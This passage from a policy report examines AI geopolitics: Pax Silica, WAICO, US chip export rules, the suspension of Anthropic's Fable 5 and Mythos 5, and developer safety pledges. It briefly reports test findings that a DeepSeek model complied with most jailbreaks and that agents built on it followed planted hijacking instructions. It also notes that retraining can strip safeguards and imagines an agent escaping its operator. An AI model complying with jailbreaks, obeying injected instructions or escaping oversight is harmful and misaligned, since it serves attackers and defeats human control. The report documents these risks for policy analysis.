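For most of BRICS and WAICO, the view that weapons expose existing differences still fits better than the view that they create new ones. China and India both supported the undemanding text on military AI but abstained in 2024 on the more pointed text about autonomous weapons, so how much a text demands seems to matter to them at least as much as its subject. The case for the second view would be much stronger if BRICS adopted common tests for civilian models that placed real demands on China's developers, and its members still split over weapons.

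## Access to chips and models as a source of rival blocs

The rivalry that divides governments over weapons also affects what they can buy. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds, and buyers in third countries increasingly have to show that Chinese companies will not use the chips they import. Chinese developers, meanwhile, publish many of their models for anyone to download. If every country adopted the safety norms of its main supplier, there could be two sets of norms. Some buyers have been pressured to choose between suppliers, but most of the conditions they face cover who may use a chip, and very few set safety requirements for models.

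### How supply could divide norms

A supplier of chips, cloud services or models can require buyers to adopt its security rules, reporting systems and software. The buyer's engineers learn those tools and build other services on them, so changing suppliers becomes expensive. Suppose a ministry runs 40 public services on one company's model, and moving each to an equally good rival would cost $100,000. The company could then impose any new condition that cost the ministry less than $4 million, because accepting it would still be cheaper than switching.

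Control over chips and models divides safety norms only if suppliers use it to impose conflicting safety rules. If two suppliers each required their own jailbreak test, a buyer's costs would rise, but one model could pass both tests. The rules would conflict if, for example, the United States required a data centre to report who owned its customers and China forbade Chinese customers to disclose their owners. The data centre could not then do business with both sides.

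### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* reported that the UAE became the ninth signatory, after Qatar. India joined in February 2026. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories of the founding declaration by August 2026 and reported that the initiative's supply chain work also covers energy and advanced manufacturing. Some Indian commentators expected a club that could control chokepoints in the chip trade, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the US State Department had always presented the initiative as more about AI than semiconductors.

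In June, 35 signatories adopted a separate AI Opportunity Statement, promising to promote regulation that favours innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as quoted in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The promise is a norm about AI rules that a government could cite against mandatory release tests. But it probably constrains members very little, since the European Union joined Pax Silica the same week and kept its binding AI law.

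The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which ten of the members signed, is mainly about security in Zhao's sense and has very little about safety. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories agreed to protect the ports, networks and energy systems on which AI supply chains depend, as well as "sensitive technologies" that would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also stressed cooperation in enforcing one another's rules against "undue access". One of the five proposed working groups is to cover AI security and resilience. No member has to test a model or report an accident, so the declaration is at step 1 on the four-step scale of depth.

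*Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected the next day to "forming exclusive groupings". However, the declaration does not bar its signatories from joining WAICO. Kazakhstan signed both the June statement and the WAICO agreement, which suggests that Washington has not informally enforced such a ban either. The National lists Kazakhstan as a member of Pax Silica, though it may have confused the founding declaration with the June statement.

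### American conditions on chips

Membership of Pax Silica doesn't guarantee a supply of chips. Singapore helped to found the initiative and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the US Commerce Department released a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore. The table summarises the main conditions in force since 19 November. Its sources are the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) for a rule issued in July and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) for the November rule.

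| Buyer or destination | Condition for advanced American chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence |
| G42 and Core42, two AI companies in the UAE | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their UAE subsidiaries | No licence |
| Other companies in the UAE | A licence, unless the company obtains approved status |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence, with an exception for certain US-related parties |
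| A data centre anywhere that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | A licence |

A company in the UAE that wants approved status applies to the Commerce Department, which reviews the company's record of following export rules and has 30 days to decide. The department keeps an export control officer in the country. G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) notes that the approval applies only if every end user of the chips is also on the approved list.

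Saudi Arabia has less favourable terms than the UAE. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The UAE's G42 received an authorisation of the same size. The UAE has since obtained its list of approved buyers, but the July rule did not give Saudi Arabia one.

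The November rule applies to the customers who rent chips as well as to the chips themselves. The limit for Chinese customers is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing power. This is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 of these chips would exceed the limit if it rented 1,000 to a company based in Shanghai, even if it divided them between two linked sites. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed can require a new authorisation if their use changes. If a data centre refuses to say who owns its customers, the exporter is presumed to have known of a forbidden use.

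These conditions are far more demanding than any joint AI safety text outside the West, because officials can check the records and a buyer that breaks the rules can lose its supply. However, neither rule requires safety tests or reports of safety incidents. If they did, the conditions would be at step 4, and the Commerce Department could, for example, remove a company from the approved list for failing to report an AI agent that had escaped its operator's control.

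The licence requirements also cover members of both WAICO and Pax Silica. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founders of WAICO, while Singapore is in Pax Silica, and the reason given for all five destinations is a higher risk that chips will reach unauthorised users. The stricter list of countries whose companies cannot freely rent American computing power comes closer to matching a bloc. It includes at least eight WAICO founders: China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, Cambodia, Myanmar and Nicaragua. These states are on the list because the United States restricts arms sales to them, not because they joined WAICO.

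The exceptions may tie countries to American suppliers as much as the prohibitions do. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients headquartered in the United States can import chips into the five newly licensed countries if they report monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Malaysian customers would then get computing power on the American company's terms.

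### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government also restricted access to models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered the US developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, in the United States and abroad.

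The US government was apparently worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that users around the world would regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reported that Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, remained available only to approved organisations.

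Unlike the chip rules, this episode produced safety commitments. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the US commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the company also promised American officials access to models before release. Anthropic added classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

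Users in Kenya or India who returned to Fable 5 therefore used a model whose safeguards an American company and the American government had negotiated. Their own governments took no part in the negotiation. This is a clear case of a norm spreading to other countries through a model, and it depended on the developer controlling the servers the model ran on.

The order also made American suppliers look less reliable. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that it had unnerved technology executives who were supposed to sell American AI abroad. In November, the Commerce Department removed a control on exporting model weights, which it had never enforced. Its standing rules now concentrate on chips, but foreign buyers can't be sure that officials won't issue another order against a single model.

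### The Chinese route

China offers models that developers can download, cooperation centres run through groups such as BRICS and ASEAN, and the training places that Xi promised in July. The models have spread furthest. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (word fragments) in the last week of June, 78 percent more than American ones, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (India's World, 2026). OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and Fable 5 was unavailable that week, so the figure is better evidence of strong demand for Chinese models than of an overall Chinese lead.

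Zweifel-Keegan argues that technical standards spread along with the models. Programmers who adapt a model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, build tools around it, which makes it more useful to other users and gives Chinese developers free research. He doubts that countries gain as much independence as Xi suggests, since they still depend on an architecture and hardware requirements that someone else chose.

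However, a country can run a Chinese model on American chips. It needs enough chips to make much use of the download. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes, so an operator would need 35 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold it. The November rule, as the law firms describe it, restricts who rents the computing power but does not prohibit Chinese models. For many buyers, then, the Chinese and American offers complement each other.

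### Whether safety norms travel with a downloaded model

A developer builds norms into a model by training it to refuse some requests and to answer others in a certain way. With a hosted model, the developer can also filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A user who downloads the model gets the trained behaviour without those outside controls, and can change that behaviour by training the model further on example answers to requests it was trained to refuse.

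In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Retraining can therefore remove Chinese political norms from a model used abroad. But it can remove useful safeguards equally well, and a criminal could retrain a model to help with fraud or computer attacks. Neither China's regulator nor DeepSeek could undo the change on someone else's computer.

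Chinese developers' safeguards may also be weak before anyone alters them. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. The testers ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on their own servers. When they used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

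These results deserve some caution because the models are now old, later Chinese models may do better, and the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules and promotes American AI exports. Still, the gap is too large for small choices in method to explain, and other researchers can download R1-0528 and check its result.

Most users of an open-weight model will probably never retrain it, because retraining takes skill and the original works well enough. They inherit the developer's choices, including any political omissions, whereas an attacker who ran into the safeguards would remove them. Releasing open weights is therefore a better way to spread habits among ordinary users than to enforce safety rules on dangerous ones.

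### India

India belongs to BRICS and Pax Silica but is not among the known founders of WAICO. It sent a delegation led by a mid-ranking official to the Shanghai conference in July but did not sign. India's World, which prepared its account with AI assistance, attributes this to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to poor relations with Beijing.

Some Indian start-ups develop a product on a leading American model and then switch to a Chinese open-weight one, which industry executives say can cut the cost of running it to roughly a tenth. The Indian government has been slow in its attempt to reduce dependence on the United States and China. In the year to March 2026, it spent 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it had allocated for AI.

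Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns that a foreign government can cut off access overnight. The June order proved him right about hosted models. His warning is less convincing for downloaded models, because an Indian company running Kimi K3 on its own servers can keep using it even if Beijing forbids further releases. The company would lose later improvements and security fixes, which is a serious problem but one that develops more slowly.

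### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has had to make a sharper choice. G42's chief executive said in December 2023 that the company was removing Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April. The membership lists provide no evidence of a bloc, but G42's decision comes closest to doing so, because access to one supplier's technology depended on giving up the other's.

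The UAE itself did not have to leave BRICS, and it accepted the group's AI declaration in New Delhi two months after the July chip rule. It is not among the known founders of WAICO, but it may not have wanted to join. Its own Falcon models also give it an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers for some purposes. Its close military ties with the United States, which officials cited when they relaxed the chip rules, would probably have aligned it with Washington even without AI.

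### Hedging and its effect on norms

The UAE and India have kept their commitments compatible, mainly because those commitments require so little on safety. The UAE can promise its BRICS partners to keep humans in charge of AI and its Pax Silica partners to protect supply chains, and neither promise requires it to test a model. India is in a similar position. However, the UAE's buyers face detailed rules on chip diversion, with real penalties. Hedging has therefore left both states largely unconstrained on AI safety, apart from their own laws, but the UAE is still subject to its supplier's security rules.

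The two cases also suggest that a safety test attached to a chip licence would probably be harder to avoid than one attached to a model, although two countries are limited evidence. G42 accepted strict terms for chips because no other supplier offered equally good ones in the same quantity. An Indian start-up that disliked the terms of an American model could immediately download a Chinese one. This difference fits the expectation that buyers accept fewer conditions when a rival supplier offers the same thing.

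A hedging state can buy from both sides, so it can also set its own conditions. India could independently require one jailbreak test for every model its public agencies buy, which would give American and Chinese developers a reason to meet the same standard.

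## What signatures, votes and texts show about coalitions

India and the UAE belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica, so neither membership list shows which group they favor. Comparing many lists gives a clearer picture of how separate the groups are. WAICO and Pax Silica have only one known member in common, but about half of WAICO's founders belong to BRICS, the SCO or ASEAN alongside at least one Pax Silica member. Governments in both WAICO and Pax Silica have also passed similar AI laws.

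### Who has joined what

The table covers sixteen states. "Testing network" means the network of government institutes that jointly test models. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that states outside Europe may sign. The list of its signatories is from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

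| State | Older group | WAICO | Pax Silica | Testing network | Council of Europe convention | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | BRICS, SCO | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Russia | BRICS, SCO | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| India | BRICS, SCO | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | BRICS | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| South Africa | BRICS | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Indonesia | BRICS, ASEAN | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
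| Saudi Arabia | BRICS | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| UAE | BRICS | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | SCO | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vietnam | ASEAN | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Philippines | ASEAN | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore | ASEAN | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | None of the three | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Georgia | None of the three | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
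| Japan | None of the three | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | None of the three | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The WAICO column is based on the 37 founders whose names are known. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* also gives a total of 37. The name of the 38th founder is not known, so one "No" in the column may need to change to "Yes".

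Two entries in the Pax Silica column need explaining. Kazakhstan's government confirmed in *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) that its AI minister signed both the declaration of accession and the separate AI Opportunity Statement, so The National was right to list the country as a member. The Philippines signed the declaration in April 2026 but had not yet signed a framework agreement for an industrial hub, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

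A "No" doesn't always mean that a government refused. The British government chose whom to invite to Bletchley, so Vietnam probably wasn't asked to sign. Only four of the 37 known WAICO founders (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the other 33 may be missing more because of whom Britain invited than because of their views on safety.

Kenya and Georgia are the hardest countries to place in one of two rival camps. Kenya helped found WAICO and also tests models with the institutes of American allies. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024 and the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are also WAICO founders, and they belong to the Global Partnership on AI, hosted by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies.

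### Two measures of overlap

The Jaccard index is the number of states that belong to both of two groups, divided by the number that belong to at least one. It is 0 if the groups have no members in common and 1 if they have the same members. BRICS has 11 members, WAICO has 37 known founders, and seven states are in both: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Together they have 37 + 11 − 7 = 41 states, so the index is 7/41, or about 0.17.

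Although the index sounds low, 64 percent of BRICS members signed the WAICO agreement. That percentage is the right figure for judging whether BRICS members tend to join WAICO, but the index is better for judging whether WAICO is simply BRICS under another name. It is not, because 30 of its known founders are outside BRICS.

The index is also lower when the two groups differ in size. Even if all 11 BRICS members were among WAICO's 37 founders, it would be only 11/37, or 0.30. If the 38th founder turns out to be Egypt, the share of BRICS members that are founders will rise to 73 percent, but the index will rise only to 0.20.

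The next table gives both measures for seven pairs of groups. As a benchmark, the last column shows how many members two groups of the same sizes would share on average if their members were chosen at random from the UN's 193 member states. For Pax Silica, it uses 25 states, which matches the number of signatories ITIF counted in August.

| Pair | Shared members | Share of the smaller group | Jaccard index | Shared members in a lottery |
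|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO and SCO | 9 | 90% | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| WAICO and BRICS | 7 | 64% | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| WAICO and ASEAN | 7 | 64% | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| WAICO and Pax Silica | 1 | 4% | 0.02 | 4.8 |
| Pax Silica and BRICS | 2 | 18% | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| Pax Silica and SCO | 2 | 20% | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Pax Silica and ASEAN | 2 | 18% | 0.06 | 1.4 |

WAICO drew most heavily on the SCO, where every member except India signed. The SCO began as a security group of China, Russia and Central Asian states, so existing ties to Beijing and Moscow may predict WAICO membership better than any shared view on AI. ASEAN and BRICS have the same score, although ASEAN includes neither China nor Russia. Geography and trade with China could explain ASEAN's score.

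WAICO and Pax Silica share only one member. If members were drawn by lottery, the two would share about five, and they would share one or none only about 3 percent of the time. This low overlap is the figure that best supports Magliveras's comparison of the US–China contest over AI to the Cold War.

However, 13 of the 25 Pax Silica states are the United States, European countries, Australia, Israel, Japan and South Korea, which were never likely to join a Chinese-led organisation. The other twelve include India, Chile, Qatar and the Philippines. If those twelve had been as likely to sign the WAICO agreement as the other 140 or so countries outside the West and its close allies, about three would have signed, and the chance of one or none signing would have been roughly 15 percent. Alliances much older than either group therefore explain much of the gap between them, and the evidence that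 AI itself has divided the remaining states is weak.

The older groups also keep Pax Silica members in contact with WAICO founders. India and the UAE meet seven founders in BRICS, India and Kazakhstan meet others in the SCO, and Singapore and the Philippines meet seven in ASEAN. Altogether, 19 of the 37 founders share at least one of these groups with a Pax Silica member. During the Cold War, few NATO and Warsaw Pact members shared a smaller group like these.

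### Washington's draft warning

Two groups with few members in common are rival blocs only if one of them also penalises members of the other. In August 2026, the US State Department came close to imposing such a penalty. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* relays a Reuters report on a draft letter to the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft warned that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China, but a US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways."

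The letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reported that the department had not publicly adopted the position. It also described Kazakhstan as the only country known to be in both groups.

The reported threat came too late to explain the small overlap. All 37 known founders of WAICO had signed by 31 July, two weeks before Reuters published its report. American officials may have given the same warning privately before then, but they evidently did not persuade Kazakhstan. WAICO gained only one founder between August and November. The threat could have put off later applicants, but the most interested governments had probably already signed in July.

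Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, probably because the declaration came from a retreat for early members of Pax Silica. All ten states that Tulsa Today lists had joined Pax Silica by February, while Kazakhstan joined in June. Germany and Chile also joined in June and were also missing, though neither is in WAICO, so punishment for Kazakhstan's WAICO membership is a less likely explanation.

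The United States would also have something to lose by expelling Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia reports that the country mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025, and that Kazakh-origin uranium made up 28 percent of deliveries to American civilian reactor operators. Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, said in January that minerals and semiconductors differed in sensitivity. Washington could therefore keep buying Kazakh uranium but refuse to share a sensitive data centre project because Kazakhstan had joined WAICO. Kazakhstan would then remain in both groups, and "bloc" would describe them accurately on advanced technology but not on minerals.

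### Votes and co-sponsors

Political scientists often judge how close two governments are by how often they vote the same way at the UN. These votes do not always match bloc membership. China and Russia are both in BRICS, the SCO and WAICO, but they voted differently on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and the 2025 resolution on military AI. India belongs to Pax Silica rather than WAICO, but it voted the same way as China both times.

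An agreement rate is the chance that two members of a group, picked at random, cast the same vote. In 2024, six BRICS members voted in favour, four abstained and one voted against, so 21 of the 55 possible pairs cast matching votes, a rate of 38 percent. The rate was about 74 percent among the 35 known WAICO founders that voted, and 82 percent among all UN members that voted.

The result depends on how abstentions are counted. China's abstention was closer to Russia's "no" than Brazil's "yes" was, but the simple rate counts China and Brazil as both disagreeing with Russia. If an abstention counts as half agreement with either side, the rate rises to 64 percent for BRICS and about 90 percent for the whole UN, which leaves BRICS well below the average but by a much smaller gap. One vote is also very little evidence about a coalition. This one was on weapons, and the Assembly adopted the two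 civilian AI resolutions of 2024 without a vote.

Co-sponsorship seems a better guide for the civilian texts because a government has to add its name. But China and the United States co-sponsored each other's resolutions. If every pair of sponsors counted as a link, the 120 or so sponsors of the American text would create over 7,000 links, including one between China and the United States. The eleven main sponsors of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons would create only 55. Researchers should therefore give a link less weight when the text has more sponsors. Brazil's work on autonomous weapons with Sierra Leone and Mexico would then count for much more than China's support for the American text.

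### Similar words

Comparing texts can show who borrows from whom, and computers can compare thousands of documents. The simplest method applies the Jaccard index to words instead of members, but it counts a shared word as a match even when the texts use it differently. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives WAICO's aim as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The AI Opportunity Statement, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, calls for "trusted collaboration, economic security, innovation, and fair competition". Both use the word "fair", but the first applies it to AI and the second to competition.

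The two phrases contain nine different main words in total and share one, "fair", so the score is 1/9, or 0.11. Even that match is doubtful, because WAICO's founders use "fair" largely about access for poorer countries, while the American-led text uses it about competition between companies. In Chinese, "safe" and "security" would normally both be *anquan*, so the phrases would share two of eight words and score 0.25, even though neither side's position had changed.

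Longer passages and better software reduce this problem but don't remove it. The AI paragraphs that BRICS ministers and leaders adopted in 2026 would score close to 1 because the leaders reused the ministers' main sentence, whether or not their governments agreed any more on safety than before.

### Similar laws without an agreement

Governments can also arrive at similar rules separately. South Korea's AI Basic Act and Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026, and Vietnam's AI law followed in March. South Korea is in Pax Silica, Vietnam is in WAICO and Kazakhstan is in both, yet all three laws place more duties on riskier systems and require some kind of notice or label on AI-generated content.

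The risk classes differ by country. South Korea has one main category, "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical care, hiring and loans. Vietnam has high, medium and low risk, and Kazakhstan has high, medium and minimal. Kazakhstan also bans some uses, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people without their awareness.

Vietnam's law comes closest to the duties in the report's invented clauses. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check against set requirements, before anyone puts it into use, and companies must report serious incidents to the authorities. South Korea requires risk management and human oversight for high-impact systems but only encourages companies to have those systems certified in advance. Separately, developers of very large models there must assess risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and send the results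 to the science ministry. Kazakhstan's law leaves more of the risk management to the owners of AI systems.

Much of this resembles the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which bans some uses, defines a high-risk class, and requires conformity assessments and reports of serious incidents. Kazakhstan's bans are especially close to the European list. But risk classes alone are weak evidence of copying, since governments have long regulated medicines, aircraft and machinery according to the harm they could do. An unusual shared detail is stronger evidence. South Korea applies its duties for very large models to those trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure President Biden's 2023 order on AI used. The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10^25, so the Korean number probably came from the United States.

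Chinese influence is harder to identify. China requires labels on AI-generated content, but so does the EU, so a labelling rule in Vietnam or Kazakhstan could be modelled on either. A requirement to file algorithms with an internet regulator or test models for political content before launch would be a much clearer sign. The main features of the three laws do not include a test like the one in TC260's standard. But Vietnam and Kazakhstan control political speech through other laws, so comparing only AI laws could miss some of what they share with China.

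WAICO cannot have caused these similarities, because all three governments passed their laws before its founding agreement existed, and its council has not adopted any standards. It almost certainly did not cause the similarities in Russia's AI law either. Klerk.ru dates that law, which took effect on 1 September, to 26 July 2026. That is ten days after Russia signed the WAICO agreement, and the drafters must have started work well before then.

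The laws may be less alike in practice than on paper. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues report, so Vietnam and South Korea had such rules in force before the EU did. South Korea has also promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A duty to report incidents has less effect if the ministry that receives the reports lacks the staff to read them.

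Separate laws also leave gaps that an agreement could fill. Suppose a Korean company sells hospitals in Hanoi an AI system that decides which patients to treat first. The company may have to assess the system twice because neither government recognises the other's assessment. If the system misjudges heart attacks in women, the Vietnamese authorities should receive a report, but Korean hospitals might keep using the system. Exchanging incident reports would reach only step 2 on the four-step scale of depth, but it would help patients in both countries more than another joint statement on trustworthy AI.

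### Motive and compliance

Governments sign for several reasons, and a signature doesn't show which one mattered most. Kazakhstan, for example, offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana and proposed a regional office there, according to The Astana Times. Kazakhstan may be sincerely concerned about safety, but a government that cared only about prestige and investment would have made the same offers.

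The American side also offers benefits to attract signatures. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that the AI Opportunity Statement covers wider access to computing power and data centres, cross-border venture capital and joint research. Bahrain signed the statement without being admitted to Pax Silica. Anyone counting signatures would class Bahrain as a supporter of light regulation, although it may mainly want data centres.

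The officials whom states sent to sign offer a small clue to why they joined WAICO. Kazakhstan sent its AI minister to the ceremony, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) names the minister for public service management and innovation as Brazil's representative. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that of the eight states that signed at the end of July, Brunei and Togo sent ministers with digital portfolios and the other six used diplomats already posted to Beijing. None of these officials had safety as a main responsibility. This fits the view that development was a stronger motive than safety, but the evidence is weak because few governments have a minister for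 AI safety.

Ratification is better evidence of commitment than a signature because it usually requires further steps at home. By late November, only two of the WAICO agreement's 38 signatories, China and Russia, were known to have approved it. Two years after the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature, only one of its 21 signatories, the EU, had ratified it. WAICO's slow start is therefore normal and is not yet evidence that its members are insincere.

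Outsiders can check compliance with a text only if it commits states to something observable. China's pledge of 5,000 training places is one example, because anyone can ask in 2031 how many people attended. Danil Kerimi, who helps oversee the UN's intellectual property agency, calls the pledge "a real number that will have to be met" (Wu, 2026, *World AI Conference*).

A decision that brings a government no training or equipment would help separate its interest in safety from its interest in aid. Vietnam already collects reports of serious incidents under its own law, so if another WAICO member proposed that all members exchange such reports, Vietnam could agree with little extra work. A refusal would suggest that it has little interest in safety apart from aid, and an offer to share its reports first would suggest the opposite.

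## What non-Western AI developers have promised

Five AI developers outside the West have accepted a stricter safety duty than their governments have in any joint text. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its severe risks. Developers also take on safety norms through industry pledges at home, their own frameworks and domestic law. Most frontier developers outside the West are Chinese. These developers have signed several pledges, but they publish few test results, and the laws that bind them barely address dangerous capabilities.

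### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies and institutes signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, according to the UK government. The five outside the West were Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE; and Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea.

According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe how they would stay below them. They also agreed to publish a framework covering all this before the Paris summit in February 2025.

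| Signatory | Published framework for severe risks |
|---|---|
| Naver | Yes, June 2024 |
| G42 | Yes, February 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | Not in METR's comparison |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Not in METR's comparison |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None by mid-2026 |

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It included Naver and G42 but not Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. This is only weak evidence that Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published frameworks, because METR may have left out documents that it considered too general. The evidence on Zhipu is stronger. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the company had no published framework more than a year after the deadline.

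The two published frameworks also differ. Naver plans to test its most advanced models every three months, or sooner if their capability rises sixfold. G42 concentrates on biological threats and offensive hacking. The commitments allow this because each signatory chooses its own thresholds. The commitments are at step 2 on the four-step scale of depth because signatories have to share information about their methods but don't have to use a common test.

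### The New Delhi pledges

The companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026 promised much less about severe risks. The first is to help produce evidence for policymakers on how people use AI, including its effects on jobs. The second is to evaluate models in more languages and in local settings, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

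The Asia Group, a consultancy, names eleven signatories. Four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket) and none is Chinese, though the list may be incomplete. The second commitment could improve safety, since safeguards often work less well in languages other than English. But a signatory that found such a weakness could still release the model without breaking the commitment.

### Chinese industry pledges

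Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the commitments in Seoul, but others may have been interested. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the commitments' creators approached Chinese companies before the summit.

Seven months later, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released its own safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and notes that the commitments closely follow the Seoul ones. The companies may have found it easier to sign at home, where a promise on AI safety did not look like a concession to foreign governments.

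In July 2025, members of the China AI Safety and Development Association launched an expanded version with seven commitments, which Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, reprints in Chinese and English. Companies are to:

1. appoint a head of AI safety and manage risks throughout development and deployment;
2. have specialists attack each model before its release or update to find weaknesses;
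3. protect training data and users' data;
4. test their infrastructure and prepare for security incidents;
5. disclose what a model can do, its limits and its possible risks;
6. research frontier safety and guard against misuse in high-risk situations;
7. cooperate internationally and help to narrow the AI divide.

The main additions were frontier misuse, in the sixth commitment, and international cooperation, in the seventh. The second commitment is more specific than anything BRICS leaders have agreed, and it applies to updates as well as new models. But it focuses mainly on a model's reasoning and its reliability in fields such as education, medicine and finance.

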